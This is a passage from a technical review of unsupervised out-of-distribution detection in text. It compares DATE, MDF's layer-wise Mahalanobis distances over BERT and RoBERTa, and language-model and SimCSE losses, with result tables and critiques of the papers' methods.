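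The argument is plausible for DATE because DATE's score depends on the network not having been trained on text like the outliers. Manolache and colleagues did not test it, and their ablations include no pretrained version. The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of detector. In *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021) replaced networks trained on each task's inliers with a single network pretrained on a large general image collection, and their results were as good or better. Their detector compares an image's features with those of the inliers, so it can work even if the network was trained on images like the outliers, as long as the outliers' features lie away from the inliers'.

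Training from scratch requires enough normal text. AG News has plenty. The newsgroup subjects have only 577 to 2,856 training posts each, but DATE still did well on most of them.

### Results on newsgroups and news

Manolache and colleagues tested DATE on the six newsgroup subjects that Ruff and colleagues used and on the four topics of AG News, treating one class at a time as normal. For each class, the table compares DATE's AUROC with that of OC-SVM or CVDD, whichever was higher. The newsgroup results for OC-SVM and CVDD are the best that Ruff and colleagues reported with any word vectors.

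| Normal class | Better of OC-SVM and CVDD | DATE |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 82.0 | 92.1 |
| Recreation | 75.6 | 83.4 |
| Science | 64.2 | 69.7 |
| Miscellaneous | 75.7 | 86.0 |
| Politics | 76.1 | 81.9 |
| Religion | 79.2 | 86.1 |
| AG News: business | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| AG News: science and technology | 80.7 | 84.0 |
| AG News: sports | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| AG News: world | 83.2 | 90.1 |

DATE won in all ten cases. On AG News it averaged 90.0%, against 84.0% for OC-SVM and 83.1% for CVDD. Manolache and colleagues report that DATE leads by 13.5 points on 20 Newsgroups and 6.9 on AG News, but they measure this against CVDD, which on average was the weaker of the two older methods. Against the better of the two for each class, DATE's average lead is 7.7 points on 20 Newsgroups and 4.9 on AG News. This comparison is demanding because the older methods use their best settings for each class, while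 DATE uses the same settings throughout a dataset.

Manolache's master's thesis, *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2021), added mSVDD, a newer relative of Deep SVDD, to the comparison. On the newsgroups, mSVDD came closer to DATE than the older methods did, but DATE still beat it on every subject, by about five points on average.

The AG News test sets contain three outliers for every inlier, which makes a high AUPR easier to reach when outliers are the positive class. With science and technology as the normal topic, DATE's AUPR was 93.5% by this measure, but random guessing would give about 75%. With inliers as the positive class, its AUPR was 62.4%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

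Manolache and colleagues also mixed outliers into the training articles. DATE's AUROC fell slowly as the share of outliers rose. At 10% contamination, it was still 0.9 points above the previous best method, which they identify as CVDD, trained on clean text. DATE's AUROC must therefore have fallen from 90.0% to about 84%, roughly level with OC-SVM trained on clean text. They cite inlier priority to justify using this kind of detector on contaminated data, but they did not measure the effect in text.

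### What the ablations isolate

Manolache and colleagues ran their ablations on AG News, removing or changing one part of the method to measure how much it contributes, and averaged the AUROC over the four topics. They report standard deviations of around four points, which measure variation between topics such as sports and science. The deviations don't measure how much results vary across training runs of the same model, so differences of less than a point are hard to interpret.

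The choice of score mattered most. The pseudo-label score, the weakest of the three on images, gave 90.0%, compared with 73.1% for negative entropy and 72.4% for maximum probability. Manolache and colleagues explain this by saying that their mask patterns are easy to tell apart, so there are few ambiguous cases for the other scores to correct. They calculate that two patterns will almost never share many masked positions. The calculation works when patterns cover 15% of the positions. At the 50% they actually use, two random patterns over 128 positions share 32 masked positions on average. (They remain easy to tell apart, because they also differ at 64 positions.)

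A more likely reason is that the RTD head has only two classes, original and replaced. A word with a 5% probability of being original has the same maximum probability, 95%, as a word with a 95% probability of being original, and the same entropy. Both scores therefore count a confident prediction that a word was replaced as evidence that the text is normal.

#### Random or plausible replacements

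Random replacement scored 90.0%, compared with 89.3% for a small learned generator and 89.8% for a larger one. Manolache suspects that a learned generator confuses the discriminator by producing text too similar to the inliers, whereas real outliers differ much more.

Some arithmetic supports the idea. Let $p(w)$ be the probability of word $w$ at some position in normal text, and $q(w)$ its probability as a replacement. If half the positions have replacements, the best possible discriminator gives $w$ the probability

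$$P(\text{original} \mid w) = \frac{p(w)}{p(w) + q(w)}$$

With random draws from a vocabulary of 30,000 words, $q(w)$ is always 1/30,000. A word that normally appears there once in 1,000 texts gets a 97% probability of being original, and one that appears once in 300,000 gets 9%. The discriminator in effect learns how common each word is in normal text. A perfect generator would make $q$ equal to $p$, and the discriminator could do no better than 50% for any word the generator produces. The discriminator would also not be trained on words from other topics, because the generator would never produce them.

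The experiment is weak evidence for this explanation. The differences are tiny, and the larger generator did better than the smaller one, even though its replacements should be more plausible. Manolache and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a learned generator isn't worth training.

#### Where the gain over ELECTRA comes from

The baseline that Manolache and colleagues call ELECTRA adapts RTD to anomaly detection. Like DATE, it uses random replacements and is trained from scratch, but it draws a new mask for every text instead of choosing from a fixed set.

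| Training task | Mask patterns | Share replaced | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD and RMD (DATE) | 50 fixed | 50% | 90.0 |
| RTD and RMD | 50 fixed | 15% | 89.5 |
| RTD only | 50 fixed | 50% | 89.4 |
| RMD only | 50 fixed | 50% | 85.9 |
| RTD only (ELECTRA baseline) | unlimited | 15% | 84.6 |

Predicting the pattern is DATE's main new idea, but adding it to RTD raised the AUROC by only 0.6 points. RTD with fixed patterns accounted for the other 4.8 of the 5.4 points that DATE gained over the ELECTRA baseline. The result for RMD alone is harder to compare with the others, because a model trained only to predict patterns has no trained RTD head and must compute its score another way.

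The fixed patterns may not account for all of the 4.8 points, because the baseline also replaces fewer words. The full version of DATE lost only half a point when the share of replaced words fell from 50% to 15%, which suggests that the share matters little. But that test kept the RMD task, and RTD alone might depend more on the share. The ablations don't include RTD alone with unlimited patterns and 50% replacement, which would separate the two effects.

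It is also unclear why fixed patterns would help. Once the discriminator has detected a few obvious replacements, it can identify the pattern and label the remaining positions without using the words there. This shortcut is easiest with few patterns, and DATE's score did fall from 90.0% with 50 patterns to 87.5% with five. But the baseline with unlimited patterns, which should do best by this reasoning, has the lowest score in the table.

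Unstable training may be part of the answer. With RTD alone, Manolache and colleagues saw the AUROC peak early and then drop steeply, so the result depends on when training stops. The ELECTRA baseline also uses RTD alone and may have had the same problem. With both tasks, the AUROC only rose or stayed level. This stability is probably a better reason to include RMD than the extra 0.6 points, because someone without labelled outliers can't compute an AUROC during training and so can't tell when it has peaked.

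### Lyrics, translations and authors

Manolache's thesis includes harder tests, in which the outliers share much of their vocabulary with the normal texts. On song lyrics, with each genre treated as normal in turn, DATE averaged 61.3% and CVDD 55.0%. But CVDD did far better on hip-hop, with 84.3% against DATE's 60.2%. One of CVDD's contexts had picked out colloquial spellings such as "livin" and "turnin", which may have helped.

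Another test used speeches from the European Parliament. DATE scored 55.4% at separating native speakers' English from English translated from other languages, and 56.0% at separating it from non-native speakers' English. All three groups discuss the same parliamentary business, so few words would be unusual compared with the normal texts.

DATE did much better at recognising authors of fan fiction. After training on 25 stories by one author, it separated that author's other stories from those of 18 other writers with an AUROC of at least 96.9% for each of the ten authors tested. With five training stories, the AUROC ranged from 67.7% to 97.4%. These texts kept their punctuation and common function words, which the newsgroup experiments had removed. DATE flagged unusual punctuation in stories by other authors. Names and places probably helped too, since an author who returns to the same fictional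 world reuses them.

Each of these experiments has a single normal class, though some classes are broader than others. Science, which combines groups on cryptography, electronics, medicine and space, was DATE's weakest newsgroup subject at 69.7%. Computing combines more groups but had the highest score, 92.1%, perhaps because its groups share a technical vocabulary. If so, the number of topics in the normal data matters less than how much their words overlap.

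## Mahalanobis distances from every layer of BERT

Xu and colleagues start from a pretrained model instead of training one from scratch, as DATE does. They use either BERT or RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more varied text. They run the ID texts through the model, record the vectors from each of its 12 layers, and flag a new text when its vectors lie unusually far from those of the ID texts. Their distance measure accounts for vectors varying more in some directions than in others.

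### Distance in units of normal variation

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, uncorrelated, with a mean of zero and variances of 9 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean. But a typical deviation is 3 in the first dimension and only 1 in the second, so (0, 3) is much more unusual. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in that dimension and adds the results, which gives 9/9 = 1 for (3, 0) and 9/1 = 9 for (0, 3).

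The general formula also takes account of dimensions that vary together:

$$M(x) = (f(x)-\hat c)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\hat c)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the text's embedding and $\hat c$ is the mean of the training embeddings. The covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ contains the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair of dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance is the square root of $M(x)$.

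If two dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1.05, while (1, −1) has 20 because its combination of coordinates is unusual, even though each coordinate is ordinary by itself. Sensitivity to unusual combinations could help detect near-OOD text, which often consists of ordinary words in ordinary constructions.

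The drawback is the large number of quantities to estimate. With 768 dimensions, $\hat\Sigma$ has 295,296 separate entries, and it has an inverse only if there are more training texts than dimensions. The smallest newsgroup subject on which DATE trained has 577 posts, so the formula would not work there without adjusting the estimate.

Having slightly more texts than dimensions is not enough either, because the estimate then fits the training texts too closely. The average squared distance of the training texts is always just under 768. If the embeddings are normally distributed, new texts from the same source average about 810 with 15,000 training texts but about 3,340 with 1,000. With only 1,000, a threshold based on the training distances would reject nearly all new texts from that source, so the threshold should be set using held-out text.

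### How well single layers do

Xu and colleagues first gave an OC-SVM the vectors from one layer at a time, using either the CLS vector or the average of the token vectors. They tested it on their far-OOD film-review problem (SST) and on the out-of-scope queries of CLINC150. The table shows the best of the 12 layers in each case. Layer 12 is the one closest to the output.

| Text vector | SST: best layer | SST: AUROC | CLINC150: best layer | CLINC150: AUROC |
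|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS | 12 | 92.7 | 7 | 62.3 |
| BERT, token average | 12 | 81.7 | 1 | 64.6 |
| RoBERTa, CLS | 12 | 89.8 | 8 | 58.9 |
| RoBERTa, token average | 12 | 87.8 | 2 | 59.9 |

A poor choice of layer can greatly lower the score on SST. BERT's token average scored 81.7% in layer 12 but 50.7% in layer 9, which is no better than chance. On CLINC150, all 48 combinations of model, vector and layer scored between 51.0% and 64.6%.

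Xu and colleagues conclude that the best layer depends on the dataset. They connect this with earlier findings that BERT's lower layers mostly capture surface features such as word choice, its middle layers syntax and its top layers meaning. An outlier might differ from the normal texts in any of these ways.

The CLINC150 results only weakly support this account. BERT's CLS vector scored 62.3% in layer 7, 61.9% in layer 4 and 61.5% in layer 12, and differences this small may have nothing to do with syntax or meaning. It seems safer to conclude that an OC-SVM does badly on CLINC150 with the raw vectors from any layer. Either way, someone without labelled outliers can't tell which layer is best.

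### From one ellipsoid to twelve distances

One way to use every layer is to join a text's 12 vectors end to end into a single vector $\Phi(x)$ of 9,216 numbers. The points at a given Mahalanobis distance from the mean form an ellipsoid, so Xu and colleagues replace the sphere of SVDD with an ellipsoid around these long vectors:

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\Sigma,\,\xi}\ R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\Phi(x_i)-c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\Phi(x_i)-c) \le R^2 + \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

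The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the shape of the ellipsoid, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in SVDD. With 9,216 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has more than 42 million distinct entries, far too many to optimise, so the method simplifies the problem in two steps.

They first assume that $\Sigma$ is block-diagonal, with one 768 × 768 block for each layer. This ignores any covariance between layers, so the squared distance becomes a sum of 12 squared distances, one for each layer. The assumption is convenient but unrealistic. Each layer updates the vectors of the layer below, so neighbouring layers are bound to be correlated.

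The second step avoids optimising the centres and blocks at all. For each layer $\ell$, they use the mean $\hat c_\ell$ of the training vectors as the centre and $\hat\Sigma_\ell / w_\ell$ as the block, where $\hat\Sigma_\ell$ is the covariance matrix of the training vectors and $w_\ell$ is an adjustable weight. Dividing the block by $w_\ell$ multiplies the squared distance by $w_\ell$, so the total is

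$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} w_\ell\, M_\ell(x)$$

where $M_\ell(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance in layer $\ell$. Only the 12 weights, the radius and the slacks remain to be found. Each text is now a list of 12 numbers, and Xu and colleagues give these lists to an OC-SVM. They call the method Mahalanobis distance as features, or MDF.

### A flaw in the printed optimisation

To find the weights, the paper gives this problem:

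$$\min_{R,\,w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot M(x_i) \le R^2 + \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

where $M(x_i)$ is the list of 12 squared distances for training text $i$. Setting every weight, the radius and every slack to zero satisfies all the constraints at a cost of zero. No term can be negative, so this is the optimum, and it gives every text the same score. The flaw comes from the ellipsoid problem, in which stretching $\Sigma$ shrinks all the distances at no cost.

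The printed problem therefore cannot have produced the published results. Xu and colleagues describe it as an OC-SVM with a linear kernel, which is nearly right. Reversing the sign of $w$ in the OC-SVM and writing its offset as $\rho = -R^2$ gives the printed problem. But $-R^2$ can't be positive, and a real OC-SVM avoids the all-zero solution because its offset is positive for data like these.

A linear OC-SVM has a different problem. It separates the training points from the origin with a plane, but here the origin is a text at the mean in every layer, which is as normal as a text can be. With two layers, weights of 1 and an offset of 1,400, a normal text with squared distances of 770 and 760 gets an anomaly score of 1,400 − 1,530 = −130. An outlier with squared distances of 1,500 and 1,400 gets −1,500, so it is scored as more normal.

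Reversing the sign of the score would fix this. A Gaussian kernel, the default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM*, would also work, because its boundary surrounds the training points instead of separating them from the origin. Neither the paper nor the usage instructions for its code, *BERT-unsupervised-OOD* (2021), state which fix the experiments used. Anyone reimplementing MDF should check the score's direction on a few obvious outliers.

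If the kernel was linear, the method probably weighted the layers almost equally. The weight vector of a linear OC-SVM is always a weighted average of the training points, which here are lists of 12 distances. At $\nu = 1$ it is their plain average, which is just under 768 in every layer. For smaller $\nu$ the average is mainly over texts with small distances, so the layer weights differ only if those texts lie closer to the mean in some layers than in others. The weights are fitted to ID texts alone, and it is impossible to tell from ID texts alone which layers separate them from outliers, although Xu and colleagues write that MDF can automatically determine which layers matter.

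### Results on film reviews and user queries

The table compares MDF with other ways of turning a text into features for the OC-SVM. Pooling combines the 12 layers into one vector by taking the mean or maximum in each dimension. The Euclidean version replaces MDF's Mahalanobis distances with ordinary distances from the mean.

| Features | BERT: SST | BERT: CLINC150 | RoBERTa: SST | RoBERTa: CLINC150 |
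|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 92.7 | 64.6 | 89.8 | 59.9 |
| Mean over layers | 81.8 | 62.9 | 91.0 | 57.1 |
| Maximum over layers | 67.2 | 63.0 | 93.2 | 54.9 |
| 12 Euclidean distances | 90.1 | 55.3 | 99.5 | 56.9 |
| 12 Mahalanobis distances (MDF) | 93.3 | 76.7 | 99.8 | 78.6 |

MDF has the highest AUROC in every column. With RoBERTa, it separates film reviews from other text almost perfectly, but out-of-scope queries remain difficult to detect. On CLINC150, the AUPR with outliers as the positive class is 42.6%, compared with about 18% for random guessing.

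Some individual queries suggest why. An OC-SVM on tf-idf vectors accepted "can you tell me who sells dixie paper plates", probably because the training queries include requests to buy paper plates. The single-layer detector accepted a question about solving algebraic equations that began "can you tell me how to", a common opening in the training data. MDF rejected both, but all three detectors accepted "what oil is best for chicken", which resembles in-scope questions about recipes and cooking times. Xu and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common each kind of error is.

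#### How much comes from the layers

The paper reports that MDF beats the best single layer by 7.1 points on SST and 14.0 on CLINC150, but both figures compare MDF on RoBERTa with a single layer of BERT. When both methods use the same model, MDF's gains on SST and CLINC150 are 0.6 and 12.1 points with BERT, and 10.0 and 18.7 with RoBERTa. The single-layer baseline has an advantage in these comparisons, since its layer was the best one on the test data.

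Comparing Mahalanobis with Euclidean distances helps separate the effect of using all layers from that of scaling by the covariance. On CLINC150, switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distances raised the AUROC by more than 21 points for both models, and using all 12 layers without the covariance scaling gave worse results than the best single layer. On SST with RoBERTa, the covariance matrix added only 0.3 points, because Euclidean distances already reached 99.5%.

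The experiments don't test a Mahalanobis distance from a single layer. The OC-SVM receives a raw vector of 768 numbers in the single-layer baseline and distances from a mean in MDF, so the comparison changes both the number of layers and the kind of feature. A Mahalanobis distance from the top layer alone might achieve most of the gain on CLINC150, or very little of it. The published results show that scaling by the covariance matters a great deal for near-OOD queries, but not that all 12 layers are necessary.

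### Two ways to adapt the model without labels

Xu and colleagues also fine-tune BERT, or train it further, before computing the distances. One method, in-domain masked language modelling, trains BERT on its original task of predicting hidden tokens, this time using the ID texts. They expect this to bring the embeddings of ID texts closer together.

The other method trains the model to tell ID texts from sentences in Wikipedia and a collection of books. It draws as many of these sentences as there are ID texts, adds a classification layer on top of the model and updates all the model's weights. It then computes the 12 distances from the updated model as before.

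| Fine-tuning before MDF | BERT: SST | BERT: CLINC150 | RoBERTa: SST | RoBERTa: CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 76.7 | 99.8 | 78.6 |
| Masked language modelling | 93.6 | 77.8 | 99.9 | 80.1 |
| Classifier against outside text | 97.0 | 81.2 | 99.2 | 80.5 |
| Both | 98.1 | 82.1 | 99.9 | 84.4 |

Masked language modelling helped slightly in all four cases. The classifier helped BERT more, but it lowered RoBERTa's result on SST from 99.8% to 99.2%. Using both raised RoBERTa's result on CLINC150 to 84.4% and its AUPR for outliers from 42.6% to 59.9%.

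The classifier's probabilities are much less useful than the distances. Xu and colleagues used them as an anomaly score on CLINC150 and got 62.1% with RoBERTa and 68.3% with BERT, even after tuning the score. This is expected because an out-of-scope query looks much more like another query than like a sentence from an encyclopaedia. Training the classifier must improve the embeddings in some way that its output doesn't reflect, but the experiments don't show how.

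#### Does the classifier still count as label-free?

The classifier needs no task labels or hand-labelled text, but it does need negative examples, which a detector trained only on ID text does not have. Xu and colleagues argue that the method is still unsupervised because the outside text is public and unlabelled and gives no information about the outliers in the test.

The second reason is convincing for CLINC150, where the outliers are short questions to a virtual assistant, but less so for SST. A quarter of the SST outliers come from RTE, a dataset drawn partly from Wikipedia, so the classifier was trained on text from one of the sources of its test outliers. This may have contributed to BERT's gain on SST, but it can't explain the gains on CLINC150.

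Lang and colleagues would probably accept the method too, since their survey lists "open-domain sampling" among the ways to make pseudo-outliers when no OOD data are available. The method can fairly be called label-free as long as the outside text is only a general stand-in for unfamiliar text and does not come from the same source as the expected outliers. Its usefulness also depends on the ID data. If the normal texts were themselves encyclopaedia articles, the classifier would have to separate two samples of nearly the same kind of text.

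### When fine-tuning is unnecessary

Fine-tuning could barely improve on RoBERTa's 99.8% on SST. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found the same for other far-OOD text. They tried to separate 20 Newsgroups, their ID data, from seven other datasets, including film reviews, image captions and the out-of-scope queries of CLINC150. They represented each text by one vector from the top layer of an untuned RoBERTa, and scored it by its distance to a nearby training text or by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean.

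The nearest-neighbour score needs no labels and had an AUROC of 100.0% on six of the seven datasets and 98.8% on the other. After the model was fine-tuned on the newsgroup labels, the same score's AUROC ranged from 89.8% to 97.3%. Uppaal and colleagues say they were the first to use distances directly on an untuned language model, although Xu and colleagues had published such results two years earlier.

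Their explanation is that an untuned model puts all texts from one domain in a single tight cluster. The average vectors of different newsgroups were only 1.5 degrees apart before fine-tuning and about 90 degrees apart after one pass of it. Fine-tuning splits the cluster into one group per class, and unfamiliar texts end up in the gaps between the groups, where they are harder to distinguish from normal texts.

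The clusters may partly reflect simple properties of the text. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the film reviews in one common dataset average 230 tokens, while the sentences in SST average 19, so length alone would separate them well. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST's sentiment labels and tested at intervals whether its embeddings could still be used to predict a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The model got worse at detecting the long reviews as its embeddings lost this information.

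Fine-tuning has the opposite effect when the outliers come from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues divided the topics of one news site into an ID half and an OOD half:

| RoBERTa | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 81.6 | 55.0 |
| Fine-tuned on topic labels | 92.5 | 87.7 |

The untuned embeddings of the two halves overlap heavily. Fine-tuning on labels spreads the topics out and makes even topics absent from the labels easier to recognise. All three fine-tuning methods in this study use labels at some stage, so the study doesn't test the label-free steps of Xu and colleagues. But both sets of results suggest that an untuned RoBERTa is enough to detect far-OOD text, while adaptation helps with near-OOD text.

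The Mahalanobis score did much worse than the nearest-neighbour score on the untuned news embeddings, even though it had the advantage of class information. Covariance scaling therefore does not always improve detection of near-OOD text, despite its large effect on CLINC150. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of distance in one score for images, which avoids having to choose between them.

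### Other ways of combining layers

Chen and colleagues provide some of the evidence about layers that the original experiments lack. They computed Mahalanobis distances on an untuned RoBERTa using three kinds of text vector. The table gives FPR@95, the share of outliers missed (lower is better), averaged over four tests.

| Text vector | Outliers from another source, same task | Outliers from new classes, same dataset |
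|---|---|---|
| CLS, last layer | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Token average, last layer | 36.1 | 56.4 |
| Token average, first and last layers | 36.0 | 47.5 |

The last two rows differ only in which layers they use. Adding the first layer made no difference when the outliers came from another source, but it cut the share of missed new-class outliers by about nine percentage points. This is fairly direct evidence that a second layer helps with near-OOD text. Switching from CLS to the token average had a larger effect, about 14 points, so the choice of text vector matters at least as much.

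Chen and colleagues credit this detector to Xu and colleagues, but it is a different method. It computes one distance instead of 12 and measures it from class means, which require labels.

They also used it on SST, with CLS vectors from the last layer and outliers from five datasets, three of which Xu and colleagues had used too. It missed 36% of the outliers. Each missed outlier scored lower than at least 5% of the inliers, so the AUROC was at most 98.2%, compared with 99.8% for MDF. Two of the five datasets and the kind of text vector differ between the two studies, but the gap suggests that the extra layers may also help with some far-OOD text.

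How a detector combines the layers also matters. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) compares several methods on about 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in four languages. It computes an anomaly score in every layer, as MDF does, then treats each text's list of scores as a new data point and looks for unusual lists. The combining step uses no outliers, but the models are classifiers fine-tuned on labels, so the results are not label-free.

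The Mahalanobis distance from the last layer alone gave an average AUROC of 92%. Averaging the distances from all layers lowered this to 74%. Combining them with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest, gave 94%, only two points more than the last layer alone.

The gain was larger with cosine similarity, which scores a text in each layer by its similarity to the closest training text. The last layer alone again averaged 92%, but the best combination of layers reached 99%. This combination measured how close a text's list of layer scores was to the centre of the training texts' lists. It also beat the best single layer, even though that layer was chosen with knowledge of the outliers.

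This approach could also run on an untuned model with all ID texts treated as one class. With Mahalanobis distances and an isolation forest, it would differ from MDF only in its final step. Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that they considered isolation forests and found the OC-SVM worked best, but they give no figures for the comparison.

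## Language-model losses as anomaly scores

Xu and colleagues trained BERT to predict hidden words in ID text, but only to improve the embeddings from which they computed distances. A more direct approach is to train a language model on normal text and use its loss on a new text, which measures how badly it predicts the words, as the anomaly score. This needs no labels or separate boundary, and standard training software already computes the loss.

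### Masked words, next words and perplexity

A masked language model such as BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the text without the words there, the masked-word loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

A causal language model such as GPT-2 reads from left to right and predicts each word from the words before it. For a text of $T$ words, its next-word loss is

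$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Perplexity is $\exp(L(x))$. It ranks texts in the same order as the loss, so both give the same AUROC, but it is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 7 means the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words at each step.

Suppose a causal model trained on business news gives the words of "bank raises interest rates" the probabilities 0.02, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.8. The average loss per word is 1.96 and the perplexity is 7.1. If the model gives the words of "striker misses penalty again" the probabilities 0.0001, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, the loss is 5.18 and the perplexity is 178, so the sports headline scores as much more anomalous.

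A masked model's score for the business headline would depend on which word is hidden. The model might give "interest" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11, but "bank" only 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. BERT usually hides 15% of the words, which is a single word in a headline this short. Hiding each word in turn would remove the randomness of that choice, but a 100-word text would then take 100 passes through the model. A causal model scores all the words in one pass.

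Both losses are averages, which matters because every extra word lowers the total probability of a text. A normal film review of 230 words with an average loss of 3 has a total loss of 690. An unfamiliar sentence of 19 words with an average loss of 5 has a total loss of 95, so a detector that used totals would score it as more normal than the review. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained GPT-2 on long film reviews from the IMDb website and used the short sentences of SST as outliers. The AUROC was close to zero with total log-probability and 96.9% with perplexity.

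### SimCSE: two passes over the same sentence

Contrastive learning trains a model to give related inputs similar vectors and unrelated inputs different ones. For images, the related inputs are usually two altered copies of one picture. Text is harder to alter safely, since changing one word can change the meaning. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, avoided the problem by leaving the text alone and passing each sentence through BERT twice with dropout switched on. Dropout is a standard training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero, here 10%, so the two passes give slightly different vectors $h_i$ and $h_i'$. For a batch of $N$ sentences, the loss of sentence $i$ is

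$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(h_i, h_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(h_i, h_j')/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$, often 0.05, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when a sentence's two vectors are much closer to each other than to the vectors of the other sentences.

Gao and colleagues compared dropout with ordinary text augmentation by checking how well the similarity of two sentences' vectors matched human ratings of the pair. The correlation was 82.5 out of 100 with dropout alone, 77.4 when one word was also replaced with a synonym, 75.9 when one word was deleted, and 62.2 when BERT replaced 15% of the words. It was only 43.6 when both passes over a sentence used the same dropout pattern. The two vectors are then identical, so training still pushes different sentences apart but does nothing to keep related ones close.

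It is less obvious that this loss should be higher for outliers. Suppose a batch contains two sentences, and the vectors from two passes of one sentence have a similarity of 0.9. If that sentence's similarity to the other is 0.85, its loss is 0.31, but if it is 0.5, the loss is 0.0003. A lone outlier far from the rest of its batch would therefore have a low loss and look normal. The score can work if the outliers in a batch have similar vectors, which is plausible because training pushes the vectors of normal sentences apart but not those of unfamiliar ones. It can also work if an outlier's vectors differ more between passes. Either way, a text's score depends on the other texts in its batch, which is inconvenient for a detector that receives one message at a time.

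### Three losses on one pretrained model

In *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022) compared the three losses on the same pretrained BERT. They fine-tuned one copy to predict hidden words, one to predict next words and one with the SimCSE loss, then used each copy's own loss as the anomaly score. As baselines, they tested CVDD, DATE, an OC-SVM on averaged fastText vectors, and BERT's masked-word loss without fine-tuning.

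The six datasets were AG News, 20 Newsgroups, Reuters, IMDb reviews, tweets labelled true or false from the fact-checking site Snopes, and a collection of spam and ordinary email from the company Enron. The normal data come from one class in the unimodal setup and from all classes but one, pooled without labels, in the multimodal setup. The two setups are the same for IMDb, Snopes and Enron because each has only two classes, so any difference between the setups must come from AG News, 20 Newsgroups and Reuters.

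Mai and colleagues also used two kinds of outlier. Semantic anomalies are texts from a class that is not in the normal data. Syntactic anomalies are normal texts with their words shuffled, so that "voip gaining ground despite cost concerns" becomes "concerns voip despite cost ground gaining". In the harder versions, groups of two, three or four neighbouring words stay together and only the order of the groups changes.

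Fine-tuning BERT raised AUROC over the existing methods by an average of 11.6% on semantic anomalies and 22.8% on syntactic ones. The syntactic gain is partly due to which methods were compared. An OC-SVM on averaged word vectors and CVDD with fixed word vectors both ignore word order, so neither can do better than chance on shuffled text. Among the fine-tuned models, SimCSE did poorly on shuffled text, which Mai and colleagues attribute to its loss using one vector for the whole sentence.

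Next-word loss was the most reliable on the harder shuffles. Its AUROC fell by 4% between shuffling single words and shuffling groups of four, while masked-word loss fell by 11% with or without fine-tuning. Mai and colleagues attribute this to next-word loss scoring every token. For example, a 20-word text cut into groups of four has only four joins where the order is wrong, and next-word loss always includes the word after each join. A masked model hides three of the 20 words, and in about one text in five, none of the three is next to a join.

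#### Losses compared with embeddings

Mai and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models' embeddings to a k-nearest-neighbour detector. It could usually detect semantic anomalies, but the losses did better. *AP-OOD* (2026) includes a similar comparison with far more varied normal data. Its language model, Pythia-160M, was trained on the Pile, a very large mixed collection of text, and the outliers came from five sources, including clinical text and Twitter. Perplexity averaged 77.6%, compared with 67.8% for a Mahalanobis distance and 65.3% for nearest neighbours. But AP-OOD's own detector, which learns how to combine a text's token vectors, averaged 86.7%. The loss may therefore beat embeddings mainly when simple averaging has discarded much of the information in the token vectors.

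Mai and colleagues looked for properties of the embeddings that predict which loss will work. For semantic anomalies, the losses did better when a classifier given labelled examples could separate normal from anomalous embeddings. This separability did not predict results on shuffled text, which depended instead on how sharply the model responded to small changes, relative to the spread of its embeddings. Next-word models were generally the most sensitive by this measure and SimCSE models the least, which fits their results on shuffled text.

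#### Contaminated data and pooled classes

In another test, Mai and colleagues trained on data that contained 5%, 10% or 15% semantic anomalies instead of clean data. The three losses still had a higher average AUROC than the other methods, and SimCSE's AUROC fell the least. SimCSE could therefore still be an option for unchecked training data, despite its weakness on shuffled text.

The lead over CVDD and DATE was largest in the multimodal setup, which matters for applications that have no topic labels. However, pretraining confounds this result. All three fine-tuned models started from BERT's pretrained weights, unlike DATE, and BERT's earlier exposure to many topics might help it handle several at once. Comparison with the untuned BERT shows how much fine-tuning adds, but the experiment had no model trained from scratch on the same losses, so it can't show how much pretraining adds.

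### Combining a pretrained model with one trained from scratch

In *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared two copies of GPT-2, using next-word loss to score texts. They trained one from scratch on in-distribution text and fine-tuned the other from its pretrained weights.

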